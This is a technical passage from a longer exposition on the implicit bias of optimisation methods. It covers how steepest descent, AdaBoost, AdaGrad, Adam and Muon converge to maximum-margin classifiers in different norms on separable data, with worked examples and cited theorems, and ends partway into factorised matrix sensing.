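A small example has inputs [1, 1, 0] and [3, 0, 2] with targets 0 and 2. The solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (0, 0, 1), whose norm is 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the negative gradient at zero is (6, 0, 4), so coordinate descent begins by raising w₁. When w₁ reaches 0.5, the negative gradient is (1, −0.5, 1), and coordinate descent switches to raising w₃. Later it also lowers w₂ below zero. It ends at (0.5, −0.5, 0.25), whose ℓ1 norm is 1.25.

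The lasso path also raises w₁ to 0.5, but then brings it back to zero as w₃ rises to 1. Coordinate descent never does this, because lowering w₁ on its own would increase the loss. *Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso* (Hastie, Taylor and colleagues, 2007) proves that stagewise selection solves a version of the lasso in which parameters may not reverse direction. This version reduces the squared error as fast as possible per unit of ℓ1 distance travelled. The lasso does so per unit of ℓ1 norm, which falls when a parameter moves back towards zero, even though the distance travelled grows.

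### Separable data: the maximum margin in any norm

Classification with the exponential loss gives a much simpler answer. Theorem 5 of Gunasekar and colleagues applies to steepest descent in any norm, from any start, on any linearly separable dataset. Let

γ = the largest value of minₙ yₙ⟨w, xₙ⟩ over all w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1

be the maximum margin in the method's own norm. Then, if the steps are of suitable size, the margin minₙ yₙ⟨wₜ, xₙ⟩/‖wₜ‖ converges to γ. If only one direction attains γ, the weights converge to that direction.

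For a single example x = (2, 1) with a positive label, γ is the dual norm of x, and the limit directions are easy to find.

| Norm | Limit direction | Maximum margin | Label for (2, −3) | Label for (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (2, 1) | √5 ≈ 2.24 | + | + |
| ℓ1 | (1, 0) | 2 | + | − |
| ℓ∞ | (1, 1) | 3 | − | + |

All three classifiers label the training example correctly, but they disagree on both of the new inputs.

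Several directions can also attain the maximum margin. For the single example (1, 0), every direction (1, c) with c between −1 and 1 has the largest possible ℓ∞ margin. The theorem then guarantees the margin but does not determine the classifier.

Soudry and colleagues had proved the ℓ2 case for all losses with an exponential tail. They also note that the limit can differ from a standard support vector machine if the model has an intercept b, implemented as an extra input that always equals 1. Gradient descent then minimises ‖w‖² + b² under the margin constraints, whereas the standard machine minimises only ‖w‖².

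### Why the theorem holds

The proof depends on one inequality: at every w, the dual norm of the gradient is at least γ times the loss. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, give a short derivation for the Euclidean norm, and it works for any other. Flip the signs of inputs with negative labels, so that every label is +1, and let w\* be a vector of unit norm with margin γ. Since the dual norm is the largest inner product with any unit vector,

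‖∇L(w)‖\* ≥ ⟨−∇L(w), w\*⟩ = Σₙ exp(−⟨w, xₙ⟩)⟨w\*, xₙ⟩ ≥ γL(w).

Now write gₜ for ‖∇L(wₜ)‖\* and B for the largest ‖xₙ‖\*. A second-order expansion of the loss, for steps small enough to lower it, gives

log L(wₜ₊₁) ≤ log L(wₜ) − ηₜgₜ²/L(wₜ) + ½B²ηₜ²gₜ².

By the inequality, gₜ²/L(wₜ) is at least γgₜ. No single example's loss exceeds the total, so the smallest score is at least −log L(wₜ). Adding up the steps before t gives

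minₙ ⟨wₜ, xₙ⟩ ≥ γ·Σₛ ηₛgₛ − ½B²·Σₛ ηₛ²gₛ² − log L(w₀).

Each step has length ηₛgₛ, so the norm of wₜ is at most ‖w₀‖ + Σₛ ηₛgₛ. If Σₛ ηₛgₛ grows without bound and Σₛ ηₛ²gₛ² stays bounded, the ratio of the smallest score to the norm is at least γ in the limit. The ratio cannot exceed γ by definition, so it converges to γ.

### The condition on the step size

The printed theorem allows any step up to max{η₊, 1/(B²L(wₜ))}, where η₊ is any finite number. The proof in the appendix needs both limits, so "max" should be "min". The proof uses ηₜ ≤ 1/(B²L(wₜ)) to show that each step lowers the loss by at least ½ηₜgₜ², which makes Σ ηₜgₜ² finite. It then uses ηₜ ≤ η₊ to conclude that Σ ηₜ²gₜ² is finite.

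The theorem would be false with "max". A counterexample is gradient descent started at (0, 1) on the examples (1, 3) and (1, −3), both with positive labels. A fixed step size of 1 satisfies the printed condition with η₊ = 1, but the first step raises the loss from about 20 to about e¹⁵⁷, and the run diverges.

The steps must not shrink too fast either. If each ηₜ is half the one before, the weights converge to a finite point, so the theorem also requires Σ ηₜ to be infinite. Nacson and colleagues avoid both problems by assuming a fixed step. If the inputs are scaled so that B is at most 1, any fixed step up to 1/L(w₀) is small enough.

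### Why early steps stop mattering

Under squared loss, steepest descent missed the nearest solution because it summed steps from gradients that pointed in different directions. Gradients also change direction under exponential loss, but the weights grow without bound, so any finite number of early steps becomes a negligible part of the total weights.

As with gradient descent, the examples closest to the decision boundary come to dominate the gradient. An example that scores 10 is weighted about 22,000 times as heavily as one that scores 20. Gunasekar and colleagues prove in Lemma 8 that, for almost all datasets, if the loss goes to zero and the weights converge in direction, then every limit of the normalised negative gradient is a non-negative combination of the closest examples.

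Suppose the negative gradient also settles on one direction z, and let w̄ be the steepest direction for z, which is then the limit direction of the weights. Scale z so that the coefficients of the closest examples add up to one. These examples all have the same score under w̄, say m, so ⟨w̄, z⟩ = m. Since w̄ is the steepest direction for z, ‖z‖\* is also m. For any other unit vector v, the smallest score is at most the weighted average ⟨v, z⟩, which is at most m. So w̄ has the largest margin. (Theorem 5 does not need the gradient to settle.)

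Soudry and colleagues show that, for gradient descent, even the bounded part of the weights eventually depends little on the initialisation. If the closest examples span the data, this part converges for almost all datasets, and the data and the step size determine its limit within the span. The initialisation affects only the limit's component perpendicular to all the inputs.

Whether gradient descent reaches the maximum margin depends on how quickly the loss falls off in the tail. Nacson and colleagues note that with a polynomial tail, examples farther from the decision boundary never become negligible, and gradient descent may fail to reach the maximum margin.

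### AdaBoost and exact line search

The ℓ1 case is much older than Theorem 5. AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, builds a classifier as a weighted vote of many simple rules. In each round, it picks the rule that does best on the reweighted examples and increases that rule's vote. This is coordinate descent on the exponential loss, with one parameter per rule, so one might expect it to maximise the ℓ1 margin.

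AdaBoost does not always maximise the margin. According to *Analysis of boosting algorithms using the smooth margin function* (2008), its margins are large but not maximal, and an earlier proof guarantees at least half the maximum. The reason is the step size, which AdaBoost chooses by exact line search, moving to the lowest point of the loss along the chosen coordinate. When every rule outputs +1 or −1, this moves the parameter by ½·log((1 + r)/(1 − r)), where r = gₜ/L(wₜ). Since r is at least γ, each move is at least γ long, even as the gradient vanishes. In the steepest descent update, ηₜ is the length of the move divided by gₜ, so it grows without bound and no finite η₊ exists.

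Telgarsky (2013), in *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting*, proved that multiplying the steps by a small constant ν largely repairs this. The cleanest bound is for steps with ηₜ = ν/L(wₜ), where the rules' outputs lie between −1 and 1. On N examples, the margin after t rounds is at least

γ(1 − ν/2) − log N/(tνγ).

With ν = 1, this guarantees only half the maximum margin in the limit, and the guarantee approaches γ as ν shrinks. Telgarsky also ran AdaBoost on a problem with eight examples and eight rules, which Rudin and co-workers had constructed in 2004 to keep it from reaching the maximum margin. AdaBoost fell short with full steps but reached the maximum margin with half steps. The threshold was about ν = 0.92, so a small reduction was enough in this example. Theorem 5 uses the same proof strategy, with general norms in place of ℓ1.

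### How slowly the direction converges

Nacson and colleagues show that, with a fixed step, the gap between the current margin and γ shrinks like 1/log t for steepest descent in any norm. An unlucky starting point can make convergence very slow. In the example x = (2, 1), if coordinate descent starts at (0, 5) and takes infinitesimal steps, only w₁ changes, and it equals ½·(log(e⁵ + 4t) − 5). It reaches 5 only at t ≈ 817,000. The weights are then (5, 5), which is the limit direction of sign descent and is still 45 degrees from coordinate descent's own limit direction, (1, 0).

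Progress is slow because the gradient vanishes, so larger steps help. Nacson and colleagues prove that the margin gap shrinks like log t/√t in every norm if one divides each step by the current loss and multiplies it by 1/√(t + 1). At a million steps, log t/√t is 0.014, compared with 0.072 for 1/log t, although the constant factors also matter. The decreasing factor 1/√(t + 1) keeps Σ ηₜ²gₜ² much smaller than the total distance, whereas AdaBoost's full steps do not. For gradient descent, Fan and colleagues cite later work that reached a rate of 1/t with normalised steps of constant size and 1/t² with a particular form of momentum.

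Fan and colleagues extended the theory to multiclass classification with the cross-entropy loss, where the weights form a matrix. They showed that under normalised steepest descent, the gap between the margin and its maximum shrinks at about 1/√t. This holds for norms of the matrix's entries and for norms of its singular values, including the spectral norm on which Muon is based.

### Mini-batches

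All these results assume that each step uses the full gradient. For gradient descent, mini-batches do little harm, because the average of the mini-batch steps is the step for the average gradient. This equality fails in other norms because S is not linear, which is also why the nearest-solution rule failed.

*The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) gives a counterexample with two training examples. In binary form, with both labels positive, the inputs are (1, −ε) and (−ε, 1) for some ε between 0 and 1. The direction (1, 1) separates them, and full-batch sign descent from zero follows it. But with a batch size of one, the first example always moves the weights along (1, −1) and the second along (−1, 1). The weights therefore stay on the line c·(1, −1), where the two scores are c(1 + ε) and −c(1 + ε), so at least one example is always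 misclassified or on the boundary, whatever the step sizes and the order of the examples.

Momentum helps because it averages gradients before the method picks a direction. Li and colleagues study normalised steepest descent that shuffles the data in each epoch (one pass through the training set) and splits it into m batches. With a running average that keeps a fraction β of its previous value at each step, they guarantee a margin of at least

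γ − 2(1 − β)m(m² − 1)R

in the limit, if this is positive, where R bounds the ℓ1 norm of the inputs. The guarantee approaches the full margin as β tends to 1, but it is very cautious. Since γ is at most 2R, ten batches per epoch require β above 0.998. In an experiment with 200 examples in ten classes and ten batches per epoch, normalised gradient descent failed to reach the maximum ℓ2 margin without momentum, came closer with β = 0.5 and converged to it with β = 0.99, well outside the range of the theorem.

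Variance reduction recovers the exact full-batch margin for every batch size, with or without momentum. The method computes a full gradient at the start of each epoch. At each step, it adds to this gradient the difference between the current mini-batch gradient and the gradient of the same mini-batch at the start of the epoch. As the steps shrink, this estimate approaches the full gradient, so the step direction also approaches the full-batch direction. The method requires extra gradient computations and has a slower guaranteed rate.

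With a batch size of one and no momentum, normalised descent can fit the training data but favour a different classifier from full-batch gradient descent. Li and colleagues analysed a dataset in which each class has its own feature and the examples differ only in scale. Full-batch gradient descent gives more weight to a class whose smallest example is small, because that example is hardest to classify with a large margin. Scale doesn't affect normalised descent on one example at a time, because every example contributes a step of the same length. The loss still goes to zero, but in the limit the weights for each class's feature are proportional to the number of examples in that class. If one class has 90 examples and another has 10, all of the same scale, the first class's feature gets nine times as much weight, while full-batch gradient descent weights the two equally.

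## AdaGrad, Adam and Muon on separable data

On separable data, steepest descent maximises the margin in its own fixed norm. Adaptive methods rescale each step using past gradients, so in effect their norm changes during training, and their limit depends on how long old gradients affect the norm. AdaGrad adds up all past gradients, so their influence is permanent. Adam averages recent ones, and Muon rescales the singular values of a whole matrix. The limits of Adam and Muon also depend on a tiny constant added to avoid division by zero.

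### AdaGrad

AdaGrad divides each parameter's step by the root of the sum of its squared past gradients. Writing gₜ for ∇L(wₜ) and i for the parameter, the update is

wₜ₊₁,ᵢ = wₜ,ᵢ − η·gₜ,ᵢ/√sₜ,ᵢ, where sₜ,ᵢ = g₀,ᵢ² + … + gₜ,ᵢ².

Gunasekar and colleagues prove (Theorem 6) that, for the exponential loss with a small enough fixed step and suitably scaled inputs, every sum sₜ,ᵢ stays bounded on any separable dataset. The first few gradients therefore do not become a negligible part of these sums.

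The proof treats AdaGrad as steepest descent in a changing norm, whose square at step t is Σᵢ √sₜ,ᵢ·vᵢ². Each step lowers the loss by at least η/2 times the squared dual norm of the gradient, which is Σᵢ gₜ,ᵢ²/√sₜ,ᵢ. The total decrease cannot exceed the initial loss, so for every parameter i and every final step T,

2L(w₀)/η ≥ Σₜ gₜ,ᵢ²/√sₜ,ᵢ ≥ Σₜ gₜ,ᵢ²/√s_T,ᵢ = √s_T,ᵢ.

The second inequality holds because the sums only grow, so the last denominator is the largest.

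AdaGrad's sums of squared gradients are increasing and bounded, so they converge to limits s∞,ᵢ, and AdaGrad turns into gradient descent with a fixed rescaling of each parameter. Gradient descent on the rescaled problem maximises the ℓ2 margin. In the original parameters, w approaches the direction that minimises Σᵢ √s∞,ᵢ·wᵢ² subject to a score of at least 1 on every example. According to Fan and colleagues, *The Implicit Bias of AdaGrad on Separable Data* (Qian and Qian, 2019) proves that AdaGrad converges in direction to the solution of a quadratic problem. The run determines s∞, so this problem can only be written down afterwards.

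The single example x = (2, 1) with a positive label shows how much this matters. Suppose each sum starts at 1 instead of 0, an option that some implementations offer. The limit direction is then (2/√(1 + 4S), 1/√(1 + S)), where S is the sum of the squared losses over the run. For small steps, S satisfies

√(1 + 4S) + √(1 + S) = 2 + L(w₀)/(2η).

With η = 0.01 and a start at zero, the ratio w₁/w₂ tends to 1.00, as in sign descent. With the same η and a start at (2.3, 0), where the loss is already 0.01, it tends to 1.60. Reducing η to 0.001 from that start lowers the limit to 1.07. Under gradient descent, the ratio would tend to 2 in all three cases.

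### Why Adam behaves like sign descent

Adam replaces AdaGrad's sums with running averages. Leaving out the small constant for now, and with all operations applied entry by entry, its update is

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ, vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ², wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜmₜ/√vₜ.

The averages discount old gradients exponentially, so vₜ shrinks as the gradients do. If a partial derivative changes little relative to its size over the period the averages cover, mₜ is close to gₜ and √vₜ is close to |gₜ|, so mₜ/√vₜ is close to the sign of gₜ.

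One step of Adam moves each parameter by at most a constant times ηₜ, so it changes each score by at most an amount proportional to ηₜ. As ηₜ shrinks, each step therefore multiplies an example's weight exp(−score) by a factor closer to 1. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that eventually the error in mₜ is at most a constant times ηₜ times the average of exp(−score), and the error in √vₜ is at most a constant times √ηₜ times the same average. The bounds need this average because the gradient tends to zero, and an error bound that did not shrink with it would not control the ratio mₜ/√vₜ.

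Their theorem assumes full-batch gradients, β₁ ≤ β₂, an initial gradient with no zero entries, and step sizes that decrease to zero with an infinite sum. It also assumes a technical condition on the step sizes, which all the usual power-law schedules satisfy. Under these assumptions, Adam's ℓ∞ margin converges to the maximum γ. As with steepest descent, the proof compares the smallest score with the size of the weights. The smallest score grows at least as fast as γ·Σₜ ηₜ, up to lower-order terms, while no weight exceeds Σₜ ηₜ by more than a constant. The bound on the weights is not immediate, because a single step of Adam can move a weight by more than ηₜ. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, the change can reach about 2.3ηₜ, but Adam cannot keep making changes that large.

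For step sizes proportional to 1/tᵃ, the best guarantee is at a = 2/3, where the margin gap shrinks like log t/t^(1/3). At a = 1 it shrinks only like 1/log t, the same rate as gradient descent with a fixed step size. These are worst-case bounds, and Zhang and colleagues saw the fastest convergence at a = 0.3 in their experiments. Fan and colleagues obtained the same rates for multiclass data, with constants independent of the number of classes. Their bound for sign descent is better, about 1/√t, and sign descent was also faster in their experiments.

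### The stability constant

In practice, Adam divides by √vₜ + ε, where the stability constant ε is 10⁻⁸ by default. If mₜ and √vₜ track the gradient, each parameter moves by about

ηₜ·gₜ,ᵢ/(|gₜ,ᵢ| + ε).

This is a sign descent step when the partial derivative is much larger than ε, and a gradient descent step of size ηₜ/ε when it is much smaller. On separable data the gradient tends to zero, so any positive ε eventually dominates. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Wang and co-workers that Adam with ε > 0 converges to the maximum ℓ2 margin. Runs with ε = 0 and ε = 10⁻⁸ therefore have different limits, although they are almost identical for a long time.

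Experiments differ on how long Adam takes to shift from the ℓ∞ margin towards the ℓ2 margin. Zhang and colleagues trained on 50 random examples in 50 dimensions for a million steps, and Adam approached the ℓ∞ margin, not the ℓ2 margin, both with ε = 0 and with ε = 10⁻⁸. Fan and colleagues used five tight clusters, one per class, with ε between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. After about 10,000 steps, the ℓ∞ margin began to fall and the ℓ2 margin to rise, earlier for larger ε. The results probably differ because tight clusters are easier to separate, so the gradient shrinks to the size of ε sooner.

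For the example x = (2, 1), we can calculate the whole transition. With the exponential loss, small steps and no averaging, Adam started at zero satisfies

w₁ − w₂ ≈ 0.2·log(1 + 0.83·ε/L(w)).

The difference is negligible until the loss L(w) falls to about ε, after which it grows logarithmically. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and a fixed step size of 0.001, the weights change as follows.

| Steps | Loss | w₁/w₂ |
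|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 10⁻⁸ | 1.02 |
| 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 1.21 |
| 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.33 |
| 7 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁻²² | 1.50 |

The ratio is 1 for the ℓ∞ classifier and 2 for the ℓ2 classifier. A million steps produce a visible drift, but reaching the halfway point would take far more.

Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, prove that this separation of time scales is general. When the gradient has shrunk to ε, the weights have a norm of order log(1/ε). Adam then behaves like gradient descent, and the distance it travels grows only logarithmically with the sum of the step sizes, but it must travel a distance of order log(1/ε) to turn the weights by a fixed angle. For step sizes proportional to 1/tᵃ with a between 1/3 and 1, the updates become gradient-like after about (log(1/ε))^(1/(1−a)) steps, while reaching an ℓ2 margin better than that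 of any ℓ∞-optimal classifier takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε. If a = 1, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps that is a power of 1/ε, and reaching the better margin takes a number of steps exponential in such a power.

Their theorem also guarantees that the ℓ∞ margin is nearly optimal at the switch, with an error of order (log(1/ε))⁻ᵃ for a < 1. At the default setting, log(1/ε) is only about 18, so the guarantee is fairly loose, and the experiments are more convincing. On eight datasets with a = 1/2 and ε = 10⁻¹¹, the updates were within about 6% of a pure gradient step soon after the switch, while 83% of the gap between the ℓ∞-optimal classifiers' ℓ2 margins and the best possible ones remained.

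One can also shrink ε during training. Fan and Szepesvári describe a result by Wang and co-workers (2026) that, for a version of Adam without averaging, how fast ε shrinks determines which classifier in a continuous range the method converges to.

### Adam on one example at a time

Full-batch gradients are another idealisation, and dropping it can change the limit even with ε = 0. Consider three examples with positive labels:

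(1, 1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, 1).

At zero, the full negative gradient is a multiple of (3, 1, 1, 1), which is also the direction of the maximum ℓ2 margin. Full-batch Adam uses only the signs of its entries, so it moves along (1, 1, 1, 1), the direction of the maximum ℓ∞ margin.

Now suppose Adam uses one example per step. The four entries of a single example's gradient have the same magnitude, so those of vₜ are equal. Dividing by √vₜ then changes the length of the step but not its direction. Over each pass through the data, the steps add up to roughly a multiple of (3, 1, 1, 1), and Adam converges to the ℓ2 classifier.

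Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, prove that on some datasets Adam loses its ℓ∞ bias when it uses one example per step. This happens because vₜ tracks the square of the sum of the per-example gradients with full batches, but the sum of their squares with single examples. The two are equal if each feature occurs in only one example, so in that case Adam keeps its ℓ∞ bias when β₂ is close to 1.

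On most datasets the limit is probably neither classifier. For β₂ close to 1, Baek and colleagues approximate Adam by a simpler algorithm that maximises the margin in a Mahalanobis norm, √(wᵀMw) for a positive definite matrix M. This matrix solves a fixed-point equation, in which the classifier determines each example's weight in the gradient, these weights determine M, and M determines the classifier. Because M depends on the data, no single norm describes one-example Adam on all datasets.

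Signum is more predictable. It keeps a running average of the gradients and moves every parameter by the same amount, using only the sign of that parameter's average to set the direction. Baek and colleagues prove that it converges to the maximum ℓ∞ margin for any batch size. This must require some momentum, because without it Signum would follow each of the three examples in turn and end up along (3, 1, 1, 1). If it cycles through them with small steps and keeps more than about 0.62 of the old average each time, all four averages soon become positive, and every later step is along (1, 1, 1, 1).

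### Muon as steepest descent in the spectral norm

Adam ignores the fact that the weights of a neural network layer form a matrix. Muon, which Keller Jordan and co-workers introduced in 2024, makes use of it. Let Z = −∇L(W) be the negative gradient, with singular value decomposition Z = Σᵢ σᵢpᵢqᵢᵀ, where the pᵢ and the qᵢ are orthonormal. Steepest descent in the spectral norm looks for the matrix D of spectral norm at most 1 that has the largest inner product with Z. For any such D,

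⟨Z, D⟩ = Σᵢ σᵢ·pᵢᵀDqᵢ ≤ Σᵢ σᵢ,

because D cannot stretch a unit vector, so each pᵢᵀDqᵢ is at most 1. The matrix D = Σᵢ pᵢqᵢᵀ attains the bound. The best step therefore keeps the singular vectors of the gradient and sets all its non-zero singular values to 1, an operation called orthogonalisation. The calculation also shows that the nuclear norm is the dual of the spectral norm. In its idealised form, Muon does the same to a running average of the gradients.

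*Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends the spectral-margin result from plain steepest descent to momentum, and so to idealised Muon. For plain steepest descent, the gap to the maximum margin shrinks at about 1/√t. The proof covers all p-norms of the entries and of the singular values together. In the spectral case, the nuclear norm of the gradient is at least the maximum spectral margin times the average probability that the model assigns to wrong classes, which behaves like the loss once the loss is small. The second-order terms are no harder to bound than for sign descent, because none of these norms exceeds the sum of the absolute entries.

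In a ten-class experiment, Fan and colleagues found that the weights under spectral descent became almost perfectly correlated with the maximum spectral margin classifier. They also found that steepest descent in the nuclear norm, which uses only the largest singular value of each gradient, favoured the nuclear-norm margin.

### Newton–Schulz iterations

Computing a singular value decomposition at every step is expensive for large matrices, so Muon approximates the orthogonalisation. It first divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm plus a small constant ε, the stabiliser, which brings all the singular values between 0 and 1. Then it repeatedly replaces the matrix X with

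3.4445·X − 4.7750·XXᵀX + 2.0315·XXᵀXXᵀX.

This is a Newton–Schulz iteration. It leaves the singular vectors unchanged and maps each singular value s to p(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. The defaults are five iterations and ε = 10⁻⁷.

The coefficients give up convergence to 1 so that small singular values grow faster. Each iteration multiplies a very small singular value by about 3.4445, so five iterations multiply it by about 485. Since p(1) is about 0.70, 1 is not a fixed point. Singular values between 0.5 and 1.25 stay in that range but may keep moving. Iterating the older cubic, 1.5s − 0.5s³, converges to 1 for every s between 0 and 1, but multiplies small values by only about 1.5 each time.

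### The Frobenius margin of practical Muon

Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that these approximations change the limit. With a fixed number of iterations and a fixed positive stabiliser, Muon converges in direction to the maximum-Frobenius-margin solution, as gradient descent does.

The reason is similar to the one for Adam. When the gradient is much smaller than ε, dividing by its norm plus ε is almost the same as dividing by ε. The resulting singular values are close to zero, where the repeated polynomial is nearly linear. The step is then a·∇L(W)/ε plus an error of order ‖∇L(W)‖², where a is the slope of the repeated polynomial at zero, which is 485 with the default settings.

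The errors do not add up to a change of direction. Under the exponential loss, the gradient shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, so the sum of its squares is finite. For the logistic loss, the guaranteed decrease in the loss at each step gives the same result. A short enough gradient descent step on a smooth convex loss does not move two nearby points further apart, so old errors do not grow. Muon therefore stays within a bounded distance of a gradient descent run. The weights in both runs grow like log t, so this distance does not affect their limiting direction. For the logistic loss, Wu and colleagues extend the proof to the momentum that Muon uses.

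The theorem requires very small steps. With the logistic loss, no momentum, default settings and inputs of unit Frobenius norm, the largest permitted step is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. For the exponential loss, the limit does not depend on ε but is still at most about 0.001. These conditions seem stricter than necessary, because Muon approached the Frobenius direction with steps of 0.05 in the paper's experiments.

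### A two-parameter example

The roles of the stabiliser and the iterations are easiest to see on a single example with a positive label, the diagonal matrix A = diag(2, 1). The score is 2W₁₁ + W₂₂. The classifier with the maximum Frobenius margin points in the direction of A, with W₁₁/W₂₂ = 2, and the one with the maximum spectral margin points in the direction of the identity matrix, with a ratio of 1. The two classifiers assign opposite labels to inputs such as diag(1, −1.5).

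Suppose that ε = 0 and the weights start at zero. Every gradient is a multiple of A, and dividing by its norm removes the multiple, so Muon takes every step in the same direction. The number of Newton–Schulz iterations determines that direction. Applying the polynomials to 2/√5 and 1/√5, the normalised singular values of A, gives these ratios W₁₁/W₂₂:

| Iterations | Cubic | Quintic |
|---|---|---|
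| 1 | 1.57 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 1.003 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 1.00002 | 0.62 |

The cubic version approaches the spectral ratio but never reaches it. The quintic version, which Muon uses, alternates between two ranges indefinitely. After five iterations it gives the weaker singular direction more weight than the stronger one, so it overshoots the spectral solution. Removing the stabiliser is therefore not enough to recover the spectral margin.

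With a positive stabiliser ε, these ratios apply only while the gradient is large. Wu and colleagues ran both versions for 500,000 steps. For every positive ε, the ratio eventually moved towards 2, and it did so sooner when ε was larger.

### Restoring the spectral margin

The results for all combinations are as follows.

| Newton–Schulz iterations per step | Stabiliser | Polynomial | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
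| Fixed | Fixed, positive | Either | Frobenius margin |
| Fixed | Zero | Either | Can be neither margin |
| Tending to infinity | Zero or fixed | Cubic | Spectral margin |
| Tending to infinity | Zero | Quintic | May not exist |
| Growing like log t | Fixed, positive | Cubic | Spectral margin |
| Growing like log t | Random, scaled to the gradient | Quintic | Spectral margin |

Only the rows with growing iteration counts describe methods that someone could implement. With the cubic polynomial, the relative error of the orthogonalisation after K iterations is at most a constant times (1 + ε/‖∇L(W)‖)·(2/3)ᴷ. If the steps shrink like 1/t and are small enough at the start, the gradient of the exponential loss cannot shrink faster than 1/t. (2/3)ᴷ then only has to shrink like 1/t², so logarithmic growth in K is enough. Even so, the schedule in the theorem starts with 4 iterations and uses 63 at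 step 300,000, whereas Muon normally uses 5. The margin gap also shrinks only like 1/log t.

More iterations do not remove the oscillation of the quintic polynomial, so Wu and colleagues average it out. They draw ε at random at each step, on a scale proportional to the current gradient, which spreads every singular value over a wide range before the iterations begin. On average, strong and weak directions then receive nearly the same weight. This shows that the quintic polynomial is compatible with the spectral margin, but the random ε is far from how Muon is used in practice. No one yet knows whether some schedule works for the quintic with a fixed positive ε.

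The cubic schedule was tested on five datasets of 4 × 4 matrices with ε = 0.1. Over 300,000 steps, Muon with the growing number of iterations closely followed the exact version, while Muon with three iterations favoured the Frobenius margin.

### Do training runs reach these limits?

For Adam, the first requirement is that gradients fall well below 10⁻⁸. Fan and colleagues consider training runs too short for this and regard the ℓ∞ result as the relevant one in practice. The threshold is lower for Muon because its five iterations amplify small singular values 485 times. Its step becomes linear only once the gradient's singular values are well below ε/485, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

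Even then, the classifier changes much later than the updates. Wu and colleagues ran Muon for 300,000 steps with ε = 10⁻³, which is 10,000 times the default, and found that the updates lined up with the gradient long before the weights came close to the Frobenius direction. An ordinary run is therefore more likely to produce a classifier that reflects the early phase. For full-batch Adam, this classifier is close to the ℓ∞ max-margin classifier. For Muon with five quintic iterations, it is only roughly the spectral max-margin classifier, as the ratio of 0.62 in the small example shows.

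However, the parameters of a large model need not all switch to gradient-like updates at the same time. Adam adds ε to √vₜ separately for each parameter, so a parameter with a tiny gradient, such as the weight of a very rare feature, can switch while the overall loss is still high. Comparing √vₜ with ε for each parameter would show how common this is in a given run.

Large language models also violate the assumptions more directly, because they do not fit their training text perfectly and so their gradients do not vanish. They also train on mini-batches, where Adam's bias depends on the data. Most runs use weight decay too, which shrinks the weights at every step and keeps them from growing without bound. For AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Xie and Li that if AdamW with ε = 0 converges, its limit satisfies the KKT conditions for minimising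 the loss under a bound on the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ∞ geometry thus appears at a finite point as well as in a limit direction.

If a run goes on long enough, the slow change in the classifier can affect test accuracy well after the training error has reached zero. Fan and Szepesvári relate this to grokking, a sudden late improvement on test data, but the change can also make predictions worse, depending on which margin suits the data. Wu and colleagues leave open whether Muon drifts towards gradient descent late in large-scale training.

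## Gradient descent on a factorised matrix and the nuclear-norm conjecture

Adam and Muon change how the optimiser turns a gradient into a step, but one can also keep gradient descent and change the parameters it acts on. Gradient descent tends to reach solutions of low nuclear norm when it trains the factors of a matrix instead of its entries. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) conjectured that in a suitable limit it reaches the solution of lowest nuclear norm, and proved this for measurements that commute. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) disproved the general conjecture with counterexamples in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*. For classification with the exponential loss, a related result holds with finite steps and any full-rank initialisation.

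### The same solutions, a different path

Matrix sensing is the task of recovering an n × n matrix X from m measurements yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩, where the inner product multiplies corresponding entries and sums the results. The known matrices Aᵢ correspond to the inputs in linear regression. We can take them to be symmetric and linearly independent, and X to be positive semidefinite. Matrix completion is the special case in which each Aᵢ picks out one entry of X. The loss is L(X) = ½Σᵢ rᵢ², where rᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ − yᵢ is the error on the i-th measurement. If m is much smaller than n², many matrices usually fit the data exactly.

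We can write X = UUᵀ, where U is also n × n, and train U. Every positive semidefinite matrix has such a factorisation, so the factorisation adds no constraint beyond positive semidefiniteness. (If U had only d < n columns, X could have rank at most d.) *Implicit regularization and solution uniqueness in over-parameterized matrix sensing* (2018) shows that positive semidefiniteness alone can leave only one solution when the measurements are noiseless. Any method that fits the data under this constraint then recovers X, so implicit regularisation is not needed to explain the recovery.

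The gradient of the loss with respect to X is R = Σᵢ rᵢAᵢ. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to U is 2RU. Dropping the factor of 2, which affects only the speed, gradient flow on U is dU/dt = −RU. The product rule then gives the flow of X:

dX/dt = (dU/dt)Uᵀ + U(dU/dt)ᵀ = −(RX + XR).

Gradient flow on X itself would be dX/dt = −R. By the span argument, if this flow starts from zero and fits the data, it ends at the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, leaving aside the semidefinite constraint.

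The factorised flow multiplies the gradient by the current X, so directions in which X is already large change faster. At X = 0 nothing moves, so training has to start elsewhere. The flow of X depends on U only through X = UUᵀ, so two initialisations with the same UUᵀ give the same path for X. The rank of X stays constant at all finite times, so a flow that starts at full rank can reach a low-rank matrix only in the limit.

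In the earlier completion problem with rows (1, 2) and (2, z), gradient descent on X never changed the missing entry z. Under the factorised flow,

dz/dt = (2 − X₁₂)·X₁₂,

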